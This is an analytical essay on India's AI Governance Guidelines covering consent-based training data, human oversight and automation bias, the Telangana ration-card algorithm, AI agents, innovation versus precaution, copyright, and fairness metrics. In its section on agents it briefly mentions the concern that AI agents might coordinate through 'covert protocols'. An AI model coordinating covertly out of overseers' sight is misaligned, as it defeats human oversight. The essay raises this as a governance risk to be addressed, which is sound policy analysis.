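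DEPA for AI Training would apply the same idea to the data developers use to build models. For example, a group of hospitals could let a company train a tuberculosis model only on chest X-rays from patients who had agreed to that use. An auditor could later compare the tokens with the data the company received. The committee thought this would make the use of personal data in training more transparent and easier to audit.

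It also conceded two limits. One is that privacy-enhancing technologies can reduce a model's performance on some benchmarks. Many of these technologies hide individual records or add random noise to what the model learns from those records, which removes some useful detail along with the private information. The loss is likely to be worst for rare conditions, where the model has few examples.

DEPA also has little control over how a model is used once it has been trained. An insurer might buy the tuberculosis model and use it to turn down applicants. Even if every patient in the training data had given valid consent, the tokens would not protect the applicants, whose data may never have been in the training set. The committee therefore wanted DEPA to work alongside bias audits, transparency requirements and sector-specific rules for sensitive uses.

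A patient who withdraws consent can stop a hospital from sharing her X-ray again, but the X-ray will still influence any model already trained on it. The guidelines suggest that companies explore "machine unlearning", which tries to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model, but doing this reliably without retraining is hard.

Tokens also control access only to data that someone is withholding. A company would not need a token to train on photographs of themselves that people have posted publicly, because the data protection act exempts such data.

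## People First and human control

The second sutra, People First, is about how AI systems should treat people once they are in use. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* say that AI systems should "empower individuals" and reflect the values of the people they serve, and that humans should "as far as possible, have final control".

These claims can conflict. An app that shows parents everything their teenage daughter reads might reflect the values of her community, but it does not empower her. Like the RBI committee, the drafting committee did not say which humans should have control.

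### Final control or meaningful control?

The government's explainer of February 2026 rewords the sutra:

| Point | Guidelines | Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on people | "empower individuals" | "strengthen human agency" |
| Values | Those of the people the technology serves | "societal values" |
| Control | "final control", as far as possible | "meaningful control", wherever possible |
| Oversight | "essential to maintain accountability" | "effective human oversight" should support control |

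Whoever makes the last decision has final control. An official who clicks "approve" on five hundred cases a day has it, even if she reads none of them. The explainer's term, meaningful control, is stricter in that it presumably requires her to understand the case, have time to think about it and be able to refuse. But it could also be looser, because a manager who sets the policy and looks at monthly statistics might claim meaningful control without deciding any individual case.

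The change in the wording about values could matter for minorities. Under the November wording, the developer of a health chatbot for tribal villages should find out what those villagers value. "Societal values" would let the developer go by what most Indians value instead. The explainer gives no reason for either change, and both may just be loose paraphrasing.

India has since promoted the principle abroad. In July 2026 Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, told a UN meeting in Geneva that AI governance must rest on principles including "preserving human oversight", according to ANI's *India Urges Human-Centric AI Governance at UN Global Dialogue in Geneva* (2026).

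### How the committee would keep humans in control

The committee's most specific advice is about "loss of control", which it saw as a risk because AI systems can evolve in ways that are hard to predict. It recommended human review at "critical decision points", where appropriate, so that someone can check or override an AI system's output before it causes harm, but it did not define these points or say who should identify them. It also wanted regular monitoring and testing, reporting protocols and audit trails, especially in critical sectors. Audit trails are records of what a system did, and they mostly help people work out afterwards what went wrong.

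Some systems act too fast for people to review their decisions. The committee's example is high-speed trading, for which it suggested circuit breakers, automated checks and built-in limits. A stock exchange might, for instance, suspend trading in a share whose price falls 10% within a few minutes. People choose the threshold beforehand and decide when trading resumes, but the halt is automatic. This works because a falling price is easy to measure, and a circuit breaker is much less useful against harms that nobody is measuring.

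*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the usual terms for kinds of human oversight. A human "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" watches the system and steps in when something looks wrong, and one "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance. The trading safeguards are closest to "over the loop" oversight.

The drafting committee used only the first term, "human in the loop", which its glossary defines as involving human expertise "to actively improve system performance & reliability". The definition mentions no power to refuse. Read literally, it would cover someone who labels training data and never sees a live decision.

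### Do human reviewers catch AI errors?

Reviewers may have automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting contradictory information. Several recent experiments have measured how well people resist it.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people in the United States to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The researchers told participants that the figures came from an AI, but had planted the errors themselves. Participants caught 82% of simple slips, such as a wrong digit, and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong cell. They caught only 31% of errors that required applying the rules for what counts as an emission.

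Half of the participants also had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one. This group rejected fewer figures and let more errors through. The effect was small, and because they also rejected fewer correct figures, their overall accuracy did not fall. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no real difference. Participants who were sceptical of AI did better than enthusiasts.

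These were online workers with little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that the choice of participants matters. Nine of the studies it collected found automation bias and four did not. All four had used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Some studies did find the bias among such experts, but the evidence for it was much weaker.

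Expertise does not always lead people to reject biased advice, though. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's research centre, had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI or a biased one. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, so they were not simply rubber-stamping it, but they were no more likely to reject it when it was discriminatory. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that professionals in interviews and workshops often put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and calls for clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

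The most encouraging numbers come from *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants made their own identification before seeing the AI's advice. The advice led them to switch to a wrong answer in 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other. Committing to an answer first may have helped, but the experiment did not test that. It also did not measure how often people overlook a problem because the AI failed to flag it.

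A reviewer is therefore worth having, but a rule that only requires one guarantees very little. Which errors the reviewer catches matters more. An organisation can measure this by planting known errors among real cases, as Beck and colleagues did. The drafting committee recommended testing AI systems but did not recommend testing the people who check them.

### Ration cards in Telangana

The southern Indian state of Telangana has used an algorithmic system, Samagra Vedika, to help decide who gets subsidised food. The system began as a police tool in 2016, and the state tried it in the food programme the same year. By 2018 it covered most of the state's welfare schemes. Much of what is publicly known about its effects comes from *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024), a Pulitzer Center investigation with Al Jazeera.

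Samagra Vedika combines up to 30 government databases into a profile of each person. Names and addresses vary between databases, so the software has to estimate which records belong to the same person. Amnesty International (2024) explains the general method. The software cleans the records, discards pairs that clearly do not match, scores how similar the remaining pairs are, and groups the records that seem to describe one person. If one of those records shows something that breaks an eligibility rule, such as the family owning a car, the system tags the claimant as ineligible.

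Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad who peels garlic for a living, lost her family's ration card in 2016. In 2021 officials rejected her application to renew it because software had confused her husband Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. After she traced the car to its real owner, the officials accepted that the algorithm was wrong but turned her down again, saying her income was too high. Reporters found that this was also untrue. She was still waiting for a card in January 2024.

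Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million cards between 2014 and 2019. It is unclear how many of those decisions involved Samagra Vedika, which was introduced in 2016. In April 2022 the Supreme Court heard a petitioner's complaint that the state had cancelled 1.9 million cards without giving the holders a hearing. The court told the state, "You cannot cancel before verification" (Chowdhury, 2022), and ordered officials to check all of the cancelled cards in the field (Supreme Court of India, 2022).

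By July 2022 the state had received 491,899 applications for re-verification and processed 205,734 of them. It approved 15,471, or 7.5% of those processed. The investigation treated this as a minimum rate of wrongful rejection, but it is not a good estimate of the software's error rate, because only some of the families who lost cards applied and some of those approved may have become eligible later. Still, more than 15,000 approvals is a lot for a system the government had called "high precision".

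Jayesh Ranjan, the top official in the state's IT department, defended the system. He told the reporters that in-person checks had depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption. He also said that the algorithm filtered out up to 95% of spurious applications, according to South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards*. That figure doesn't measure how many eligible families the system wrongly flags. Outsiders also cannot easily check the figure, since the state refused to release the source code and Amnesty International could not complete an audit without access to the software.

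State officials have since gone door to door to check new ration card applications (The Siasat Daily, *Telangana to verify new ration card applications door-to-door*). In July 2025 the state began distributing more than 560,000 new cards, which brought the total to about 9.6 million households (South First, *No bribes, no brokers*, 2025). In August 2026 it launched cards with QR codes for 10.5 million families (Hindustan Times, *Telangana CM Reddy launches smart ration cards for 10.5 million families*, 2026). It is unclear how much Samagra Vedika still influences who gets a card.

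### What the sutra would have required of the officials

The cancellations happened years before the guidelines, but they are a good test of the second sutra. On a literal reading, the officials may have complied with the part about control, since they had the last word on applications and could overrule the algorithm. But they had to provide reasons and evidence only when they overruled it. This requirement was similar to, but heavier than, the extra work that made participants in Beck and colleagues' study reject fewer figures.

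The phrase "as far as possible" would have required more, because officials used to visit applicants at home and clearly could have visited a family before cancelling its card. The committee's advice on reviewing outputs before they cause harm also supports such a visit. Under the explainer's wording, officials would also need to know why the system had flagged someone. SQ Masood, the activist who brought the court case, said that local officials could once explain a rejection but now "just don't know".

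The demand to "empower individuals" is the hardest to reconcile with what happened, because Bee had to disprove a record that the state had wrongly attached to her. Meeting that demand would require officials to tell the family which record was the problem, keep supplying subsidised rice until an official had visited, and give written reasons for cancelling a card as well as for keeping one. Visits are expensive, and Ranjan's point about corruption is fair, but written reasons and random rechecks would limit opportunities for bribery. A mistake is also expensive for the family, which pays about 40 rupees for a kilogramme of rice instead of one.

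All of this is an interpretation, and a state official could defend a different one. The sutra refers to the values of the people the technology serves. In Telangana, those people could be families who need food or taxpayers who want less fraud.

It is also unclear who would hold the officials to any interpretation of the sutra. Part 4 of the guidelines advises industry and regulators but has no separate advice for state departments that use AI on their own citizens. The annex that matches harms to laws does not mention people wrongly losing benefits. This gap is serious because other states have similar systems. The Reporters' Collective found that thousands of people in Haryana lost their pensions after a government database wrongly listed them as dead.

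### AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task by taking many actions in a row, often without asking anyone. The drafting committee wrote that agents "may require us to rethink our current approaches to governance", and worried that they might coordinate through "covert protocols". But it proposed much the same remedies as for other AI systems, namely monitoring, audit trails and human review at critical decision points.

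*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* identifies a problem with the usual models of oversight, which were designed for classifiers. A classifier sorts a case into a category and passes the result to a human, who decides what to do, whereas an agent can act on the result itself.

Suppose Telangana used an agent to clean its welfare records. Overnight it might merge thousands of entries, correct addresses, draft letters and deactivate cards. An official who had to approve every step would soon stop reading them. If she approved only the cancellations, she would see a file showing that Syed Ali owns a car, with no sign that the agent had mistakenly merged two men's records many steps earlier. The merge would have been the critical decision point, but it would have looked like routine clerical work.

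It would be safer to sort the agent's actions by how easily someone can undo them. The agent could search freely and propose merges, as long as the original records stayed intact. It could not cancel a card until an official had visited the family. If it proposed far more cancellations in a day than usual, it would stop automatically. The audit trail would need to record every merge, so that an official could trace a car back to the record it came from.

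This approach, which the committee already accepted for high-speed trading, depends more on limits set in advance than on review. A company might therefore argue that its agent works too fast for human approval and that final control is not "possible". That argument is reasonable for a trade that has to happen within milliseconds. It is much weaker for a ration card, because the state can wait a week for someone to visit.

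## Innovation over Restraint

The third sutra is the only one that ranks one aim above another. It describes AI as a pathway to national goals, calls for innovators to reduce potential harm, and ends with a rule: "All other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint."

The ranking fits awkwardly with the rest of the *India AI Governance Guidelines*. In the introduction, the committee called technical progress and the reduction of risk "seemingly competing but in fact complementary", and it often wrote of balancing them. A ranking is needed only if the two aims sometimes conflict, so the committee probably expected some conflicts and wanted regulators to know which aim to favour.

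How strongly the sutra favours innovation depends on two qualifiers, "all other things being equal" and "responsible", neither of which the glossary defines. The government's explainer repeats the sutra's full wording in its account of the sutras, but its key takeaways mention only "innovation over restraint", which is a much stronger rule than the one the committee wrote.

### Two readings of the rule

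"All other things being equal" could mean that releasing a product and restraining it have the same expected harm, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Restraint can also do harm if people go without something useful. On this reading, a regulator would estimate the expected harm of each option and use the sutra only to break a tie. Ties would be rare, and few people would object to the rule.

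The phrase could also mean that nobody yet knows how the harms compare. This is true of most new AI products, so the rule would apply constantly. A product would go ahead unless a regulator or critic could show that it was likely to do more harm than good.

The tie-breaking reading fits the words better, since "unknown" does not mean "equal". But the burden-of-proof reading seems closer to what the committee wanted, because a mere tie-breaker would hardly deserve to be one of seven principles, and the same sutra calls on governments to "actively encourage adoption".

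The word "responsible" could limit the sutra a lot or hardly at all, depending on its meaning. If a company has to test its product to count as responsible, it must produce some evidence of safety before the sutra applies to it. If being responsible only means obeying the law and having good intentions, the company can qualify without that evidence.

The comparison is also lopsided, because the committee set *responsible* innovation against restraint of any kind. Almost everyone would prefer responsible innovation to a pointless ban, but the sutra is little help with the harder choice between responsible innovation and well-judged restraint, such as a three-month delay for testing.

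### The precautionary principle

The best-known rule that favors restraint is the precautionary principle. Its standard version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 UN conference on the environment. It states that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" to postpone "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation".

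This is milder than the principle is often thought to be, because it does not require a ban or specify who has to prove what. India's Supreme Court went further in 1996 in *Vellore Citizens' Welfare Forum v. Union of India*, a case about tanneries polluting land and water in Tamil Nadu. The court treated the principle as part of Indian law and put the "onus of proof" on the developer or industrialist to show that an activity is environmentally benign.

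The tie-breaking reading of the sutra is mostly compatible with the Rio version, since both allow a regulator to act on an estimate. The burden-of-proof reading is not, because it treats uncertainty as a reason to let a product go ahead, which is nearly the reverse of the Supreme Court's rule.

### A voice assistant for pesticide advice

The committee listed agriculture among the fields where voice-supported AI applications are "creating real positive impact", but gave no figures. Suppose a company offers farmers an assistant that answers questions about pesticides over the phone, in their own language. Trials show it saves the average farmer 1,000 rupees a season, mostly on sprays she did not need. Each farmer asks it about a dose once a season. A wrong answer costs her 50,000 rupees on average, through a lost crop or a hospital bill, but nobody has measured how often the assistant gives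 one.

Holding the assistant back costs each farmer 1,000 rupees. Releasing it costs her the error rate multiplied by 50,000 rupees. The two are equal at an error rate of 2%, so the assistant is worth releasing if it makes fewer errors than that. The rules give different advice while the rate is unknown:

| Rule | What to do now | Who has to produce evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sutra as a tie-breaker | No answer until someone estimates the error rate | Whoever makes the decision |
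| Sutra as a burden of proof | Release the assistant, and restrict it only if someone shows that the rate is above 2% | The regulator or the farmers |
| Rio version of precaution | Take affordable precautions at once, such as passing questions about doses to a human adviser | Nobody in particular |
| Supreme Court's version of precaution | Hold the assistant back until tests show that errors are rare enough | The company |

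The burden-of-proof reading places the burden on people who have little of the evidence, because the company has the recordings. A farmer whose crop dies will probably blame the weather, the pest or the chemical. Unless the company shares its records, the error rate could stay above 2% for years without anyone being able to show it.

But the Supreme Court's version has drawbacks too. Farmers who cannot use the assistant will keep spraying, and some will ask the shopkeeper who sells the pesticide for advice. The shopkeeper earns more when they buy more, and nobody has measured the shopkeeper's error rate either.

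The obvious solution is to measure the assistant's error rate, which should be fairly cheap. If an agronomist checks 150 randomly chosen answers and finds no mistakes, the rate is probably below 2%, because an assistant that got 2% wrong would pass this test only about one time in twenty. The questions would have to come from real calls, with regional dialects, poor connections and local names for pests. A regulator might also want a much lower threshold than 2%, because an average puts deaths on the same scale as financial losses.

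If "responsible" innovation includes a test like this, most of the disagreement between the sutra and the precautionary principle disappears in this case. India's Insecticides Act of 1968 already requires companies to register a pesticide, with evidence that it is safe and effective, before they can sell it. It would be odd not to require evidence for a machine that tells people how much of the pesticide to use.

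### Instructions to regulators

In Part 4 the committee turned the sutra into advice for regulators, telling them to give priority to cases of "real and present harm or a threat to life, livelihood or well-being". The word "threat" includes harm that has not happened yet. A wrong pesticide dose threatens life, so a regulator could act before anyone was poisoned. The executive summary shortens the advice to "mitigating real harms", which could easily suggest that regulators must wait until harm occurs.

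Regulators also need a way to find out about harm. Until the proposed national database of AI incidents exists, they will have to rely heavily on complaints and news reports, which are more likely to reveal a fake video of a politician than thousands of slightly wrong doses of medicine.

The committee also advised regulators to avoid "compliance-heavy requirements", such as licences and mandatory approvals, "unless deemed necessary". It did not say how to judge necessity, so a regulator that considers a licensing scheme necessary can still create one if its existing legal powers allow it.

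Regulators should choose whichever industry code, technical standard, advisory or binding rule is "most useful, relevant, and least burdensome" for their objective. These criteria often conflict. An advisory places very little burden on companies, partly because they can ignore it. A sensible regulator would first rule out the instruments that would not work, then choose the least burdensome of the rest. For the pesticide assistant, the regulator might first publish a standard test, then make it compulsory if companies did not use it.

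It is less clear which regulator would do this. The committee listed the Ministry of Agriculture among the agencies responsible for AI in their own fields, but its list of sector regulators covers finance, telecoms and health, not farming.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox is a supervised, small-scale trial of a product in which the company has some protection from legal penalties. The committee recommended "reasonable legal immunities" for such trials, provided that they produce evidence and that details of what was tested, which safeguards the company used and what risks appeared are made public. The explainer also recommends sandboxes, but doesn't mention the immunity or the publication.

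This is probably the committee's best answer to the problem of unknown harm. The pesticide assistant could start with two thousand farmers in one district, while an agronomist reviewed its answers and the regulator published the error rate. Without publication, only the company and its supervisor would learn anything, and a regulator in another state or a rival building a similar product would have to start again.

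The committee did not say what the immunity should cover. Waiving a fine for breaking a rule is very different from taking away a farmer's right to claim compensation for a ruined crop. A regulator or Parliament would have to decide which kind of immunity to grant. A fair scheme would waive the fine but still make the company compensate anyone it harmed.

The committee suggested offering sandbox access as a reward to companies that adopt voluntary safeguards, but its action plan calls for pilots "in high-risk domains". A careful company with a harmless product might qualify most easily, although regulators would learn the least from a trial of that product.

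### The copyright dispute

Copyright is a good test of the sutra because the committee took a position on it and another part of the government then disagreed. Companies train AI models on huge collections of text, images and music, much of it under copyright. An exception for text and data mining would let them copy these works for computer analysis without permission. The committee noted that the EU, Japan, Singapore and the UK have versions of this exception.

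The drafting committee read the Indian Copyright Act as allowing "fair dealing" only for limited purposes, such as private research, and not for commercial use, so many kinds of AI training might be illegal. The Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT), part of the commerce ministry, had already set up a separate committee on the question in April 2025. The drafting committee suggested that the DPIIT committee consider an approach that "enables Text and Data Mining" while protecting copyright holders.

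The DPIIT committee rejected the idea a month after the guidelines came out. DPIIT's *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025) argues that a blanket exception for commercial training would leave creators "powerless to seek compensation". The committee also rejected an exception with a right to opt out. Small creators might not know about the right, it reasoned, and would struggle to find out whether a company had copied their work anyway. It proposed a compulsory licence instead, which would work as follows:

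1. Developers could train on any copyrighted work that they had accessed lawfully. Copyright holders could not refuse.
2. Developers would pay a percentage of their revenue from AI systems trained on such works. A government-appointed committee would set the rate, and the courts could review it.
3. A single non-profit body, made up of organisations that represent copyright holders, would collect the money.
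4. Those organisations would pay creators, including non-members who had registered their works.

Most of the technology companies that the DPIIT committee consulted wanted a blanket exception, and a few supported one with an opt-out. The content industry unanimously wanted voluntary licensing, which would let it negotiate a price or refuse. Under the proposal, which neither side had asked for, developers would have to pay creators for access to their work, and creators could not refuse it.

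The software association NASSCOM, which had members on the DPIIT committee, dissented. It wanted an exception that covered commercial training, as long as developers had lawful access to the works. Copyright holders would be able to opt out through a machine-readable notice on open websites, or through contract terms for material behind a login or paywall. The drafting committee seems to have had something close to this in mind. The department then gave the public 30 days to comment, according to Free Press Journal's *DPIIT Releases Draft Policy On AI Copyright, Proposes Hybrid Licensing Model*.

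Meanwhile, the news agency ANI was suing OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, for training on its articles. On 24 July 2026, Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court refused to order OpenAI to stop while the case continued. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) called it the first Indian decision to consider whether training a language model on copyrighted material infringes copyright. Bansal provisionally found that the training was fair dealing. He observed that OpenAI used the stored articles privately and did not give the public access to them, according to Srivastava's *OpenAI did not violate copyright laws by using ANI news*. He also found that ANI had not shown that ChatGPT memorised its articles, and that the answers ChatGPT composed after looking up news were not substantially similar to the originals.

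Part of his reasoning closely resembles the third sutra. He wrote that an injunction would be "detrimental to the growth of AI", particularly to language models being developed in India, and would hurt millions of users, many of whom do not pay. He also thought developing a model would be "economically unviable" if training required licences from many sources.

That last argument counts against voluntary licensing more than against the DPIIT plan, which would replace many negotiations with one payment. Thyagarajan, in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, pointed out that the ruling does not mean licences can never be required. But the ruling weakens the drafting committee's case for changing the law. The committee wanted an exception because it thought existing law might not cover AI training, and the judge has provisionally found that it does.

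The ruling may not last, as ANI has appealed and the High Court asked OpenAI in mid-September to respond. ANI's main argument is that Indian law provides for fair dealing, not "fair use" (Business Standard, *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling*, 2026). Fair dealing covers purposes listed in the statute, while fair use, the American doctrine, is open-ended and easier to apply to a new technology.

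The DPIIT committee has not yet published its second paper, on who owns the copyright in AI-generated works and who is liable when those works infringe someone else's copyright. The government had said the paper would appear by February 2026. In October, Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported that it was not ready.

The sutra does little to settle the dispute. If it is a tie-breaker, it doesn't apply, because other things are not equal when free training material for one industry means lost income for another. If it sets a burden of proof, it would let training continue while publishers tried to prove harm. The interim order has the same effect, but Indian courts require anyone seeking an interim injunction to make out a case, with or without the sutra.

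Ranking innovation above restraint also does not determine who should pay for innovation. The royalty in the DPIIT plan would make innovation more expensive, as electricity bills do, but the plan would not stop anyone from training a model. Its supporters could therefore claim to follow the sutra just as well as NASSCOM can.

### Does the rule favour industry?

There is a reasonable case that the slogan favours companies over the people their products harm. A company benefits as soon as it can release a product, while people harmed by its errors may need years to collect evidence. People also repeat the slogan more readily than its qualifiers, as the explainer's takeaways show. A lobbyist who wants to stop a new safety rule can quote "Innovation over Restraint", and the regulator then has to explain what "all other things being equal" means.

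This objection has two good replies. The first is that innovation also benefits users, such as the farmer who stops buying sprays she does not need. The second is that heavy approval rules can favour large companies, because a startup in Nagpur often can't afford the compliance department that a multinational can. But neither reply justifies putting the burden of proof on the people who might be harmed.

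The government's own reply was more sweeping. According to the Press Information Bureau, Jitin Prasada told Parliament in December 2025 that the guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems". He described their approach as risk-based, evidence-led and proportional, and acknowledged that AI could lead to bias, exclusion and unfair outcomes.

The guidelines are non-binding and do not define "high-risk". The committee left the classification of risks to its action plan. The closest it came to a restriction was saying that high-risk applications in sectors such as health or finance "may require additional safeguards". Existing laws already restrict such systems, which may be what Prasada meant, but they also restrict low-risk systems and products unrelated to AI.

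He could have given a better answer by citing the advice in Part 4 about threats to life, livelihood or well-being, which supports action before anyone has been hurt. It is only advice, but it answers the objection more directly than his claim about high-risk systems.

The consultancy EY's analysis, *AI governance guidelines*, suggests that the real test may be whether India can maintain its preference for innovation as the technology and its risks evolve. But if the sutra's qualifiers are meant to limit that preference, it should weaken when evidence of serious harm emerges. The IT minister's October 2026 statement that the risks now warrant a law is therefore compatible with the sutra, at least if he thinks other things are no longer equal.

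## Fairness and Equity

Under the fourth sutra, developers should design and test AI systems to produce "fair, unbiased" results that do not discriminate against "anyone, including those from marginalised communities". The sutra also calls for using AI to promote inclusive development, which the *India AI Governance Guidelines* describe as a key goal of India's approach.

A system can meet one of these aims without meeting another. A voice assistant for government services might work well in Hindi but badly in Santali, a tribal language. It would include many people who cannot read a form, but it would serve the Santali speakers among them much worse than the Hindi speakers.

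### Definitions without a measure

The glossary defines fairness as "ensuring AI decisions are free from harmful bias or discrimination" and equity as "fair treatment of individuals". Bias is a "systematic difference in treatment" of some objects, people or groups compared with others. The definition of equity therefore depends on that of fairness, which depends on that of bias.

Of fairness, equity and bias, only bias could be measured from its glossary definition, but that definition is too broad to use alone. A hiring tool that passes qualified applicants more often than unqualified ones treats the two groups systematically differently, as employers intend. Whether such a difference is a problem depends on the word "harmful", which the glossary does not define. The definition of equity is also odd, because it adds almost nothing to fairness, while people often use the word to mean making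 allowance for unequal starting points.

The government's explainer emphasises marginalised groups more than the November text does. It describes avoiding discrimination "particularly against marginalised communities", while the November text protects "anyone, including" them. An employer might lower the pass mark for Dalits, members of castes that others treated as untouchable, to make up for worse schooling. A Brahmin applicant who just missed the ordinary pass mark could then quote the November wording against the employer. The explainer's wording makes the lower pass mark easier to defend, though it doesn't permit discrimination against Brahmins.

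The explainer also refers to the risk of "unequal outcomes", a phrase that is not in the original sutra. Read literally, the phrase would mean comparing how many people from each group get the job. The explainer gives no reason for either change, and the changes may not be intended to alter the meaning.

### A hiring tool and two groups of applicants

Suppose a company uses an AI tool to screen 1,000 job applicants, half from group A and half from group B. More of the applicants in group A are qualified, but the tool is equally accurate for both groups:

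| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Qualified applicants | 300 | 200 |
| Qualified applicants who pass | 240 (80%) | 160 (80%) |
| Unqualified applicants who pass | 20 (10%) | 30 (10%) |
| All applicants who pass | 260 (52%) | 190 (38%) |
| Share of those passed who are qualified | 92% | 84% |

The tool is fair if fairness means equal error rates, which researchers call equalised odds. A qualified applicant has an 80% chance of passing, whichever group she belongs to. This is probably the measure that matters most to her.

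A hiring system that passes 52% of group A and 38% of group B is unfair by the standard of statistical parity, which requires equal selection rates. Someone who wants companies to stop hiring mostly from one community would look at this gap first.

The tool also fails predictive parity, which requires that people who pass be equally likely to be qualified in both groups. Among those who pass, 92% of group A are qualified but only 84% of group B. An employer who noticed this might start to distrust passes from group B, although the tool makes mistakes at the same rates in both groups.

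No adjustment to the tool can fix all of this. Let *t* be the share of qualified applicants who pass and *f* the share of unqualified applicants who pass, with both the same across groups. Group A's selection rate is then 0.6*t* + 0.4*f*, and group B's is 0.4*t* + 0.6*f*. The gap between them is 0.2(*t* − *f*), which is zero only if *t* equals *f*. The tool is then no better than a lottery, and 60% of the people it passes from group A would be qualified, compared with 40% from group B. A perfect tool would have equal error rates and pass only qualified people, but it would still pass 60% of group A and 40% of group B.

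The company could drop equal error rates and aim for equal selection rates. To raise group B's selection rate to 52%, it would have to pass another 70 people. Only 40 qualified applicants from group B are left, so at least 30 of the extra places would go to unqualified people. Lowering group A's rate to 38% would mean rejecting 70 people the tool had passed, at least 50 of them qualified.

Whether that is worth doing depends largely on why the groups differ. If "qualified" means having a degree from one of a few expensive English-medium colleges, the gap may reflect whose parents could pay, and equal error rates would carry that gap into hiring. If "qualified" means holding a pilot's licence for a job flying airliners, equal error rates are much easier to defend.

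The guidelines do not specify a measure of fairness. That is probably right for a document that covers everything from loans to X-rays, but they could have recommended that each sector regulator choose one, or that companies publish all three. Without either recommendation, a company can report whichever figure makes its product look best and still claim to follow the sutra.

### The Telecommunication Engineering Centre's standard

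India already has an official method for turning such measures into a score. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), the technical arm of the Department of Telecommunications, published a voluntary fairness standard in 2023. TEC drew on NITI Aayog's principles of equality, inclusivity and non-discrimination, according to OpenGov Asia's *India Advancing Responsible AI*. Governments, companies and non-profits can all use the standard. The Guidelines list it as issued in one annex and as a draft in another, but their action plan still treats common fairness standards as a medium-term task.

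*Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard* (Agarwal, Kumar and Nene, 2025) describes how an assessment works. Agarwal and Kumar work at TEC.

1. The assessor fills in a questionnaire that classifies the risk of bias as high, medium or low. It covers risks from the system's components, its data and its models, according to *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025).
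2. The assessor chooses measures of fairness that suit the system's use, and sets a threshold for each.
3. The assessor tests the system in various scenarios and compares the results for different groups. The measures are combined into a Bias Index for each protected attribute, such as gender, and an overall Fairness Score. A score near 1 means little bias.

The Bias Index is a kind of average distance between the results and their ideal values. To calculate it, the assessor squares the difference between each measure's result and its ideal value, averages the squares, and takes the square root. The Fairness Score is 1 minus the square root of the average of the squared Bias Indexes.

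With only one protected attribute, the Fairness Score is simply 1 minus the Bias Index. The hiring tool above would score as follows:

| Measure chosen | Result | Fairness Score |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in pass rates among the qualified | 0 | 1.00 |
| Difference in selection rates | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Both of these | 0 and 0.14 | 0.90 |
| Ratio of selection rates, minus 1 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

The same tool can score as perfect or mediocre, depending on step 2. A Fairness Score is nearly meaningless unless the certificate names the measures behind it, and two companies can compare scores only if they used the same measures.

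There is little evidence that anyone uses the standard. No company or government body appears to have published a certificate, and Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal (2026) wrote in *Nishpaksh* that practical tools for applying the standard "remain largely absent". They built an open-source tool to fill this gap. It guides an assessor through the questionnaire, the choice of measures and the tests, then produces a report in the standard's format. Avinash Agarwal, who worked on both papers, also sat on the drafting committee.

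The researchers first tried the tool on COMPAS, a well-known American dataset on whether criminal defendants reoffended, which covers race and sex but not caste. They trained a "fair" baseline model and two models that they expected to be biased. The baseline did worse on all five measures than the model they expected to be racially biased, with a gap in selection rates of 0.187 compared with 0.106. These results contradict their conclusion that the baseline came closest to equal treatment.

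Prakash and colleagues also define the Bias Index differently, comparing each result with the baseline model's result, whereas Agarwal and colleagues' earlier paper compares it with its ideal value. The newer definition gives the baseline a perfect score however unfair it is, so the ideal values are better suited to certifying a system.

Another problem is that the standard focuses on tabular data, such as a spreadsheet of applicants' ages, degrees and test scores, while many employers now have language models read CVs as text. Agarwal and colleagues proposed extending the standard to images, text and language models. One of their suggested tests swaps "he" for "she" and checks whether the system performs equally well.

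The software association NASSCOM wanted TEC to try the draft on the government's own systems, including Digi Yatra, which uses face recognition at airports, and the automated allocation of income tax assessments. It also suggested labels showing a product's fairness score. Public trials would have been a good way to find the standard's faults, although the standard was designed for tabular data and would have been hard to apply to Digi Yatra's photographs.

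A second standards body, the Bureau of Indian Standards, is also working on bias. Its *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2025) is a draft identical to an existing international document, and it has published another such draft on reducing unwanted bias (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2025). Neither is in the guidelines' annex of the bureau's standards. Copying international texts saves time and helps exporters, but is unlikely to help an Indian employer much with caste bias.

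### Caste, religion and gender in AI models

Most research on AI bias in India concerns language models. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025) prompted OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to write more than 7,200 stories about Indian life events such as weddings, then compared the characters' castes and religions with census figures. The model greatly overrepresented dominant groups, and prompts that encouraged diversity had limited and inconsistent effects.

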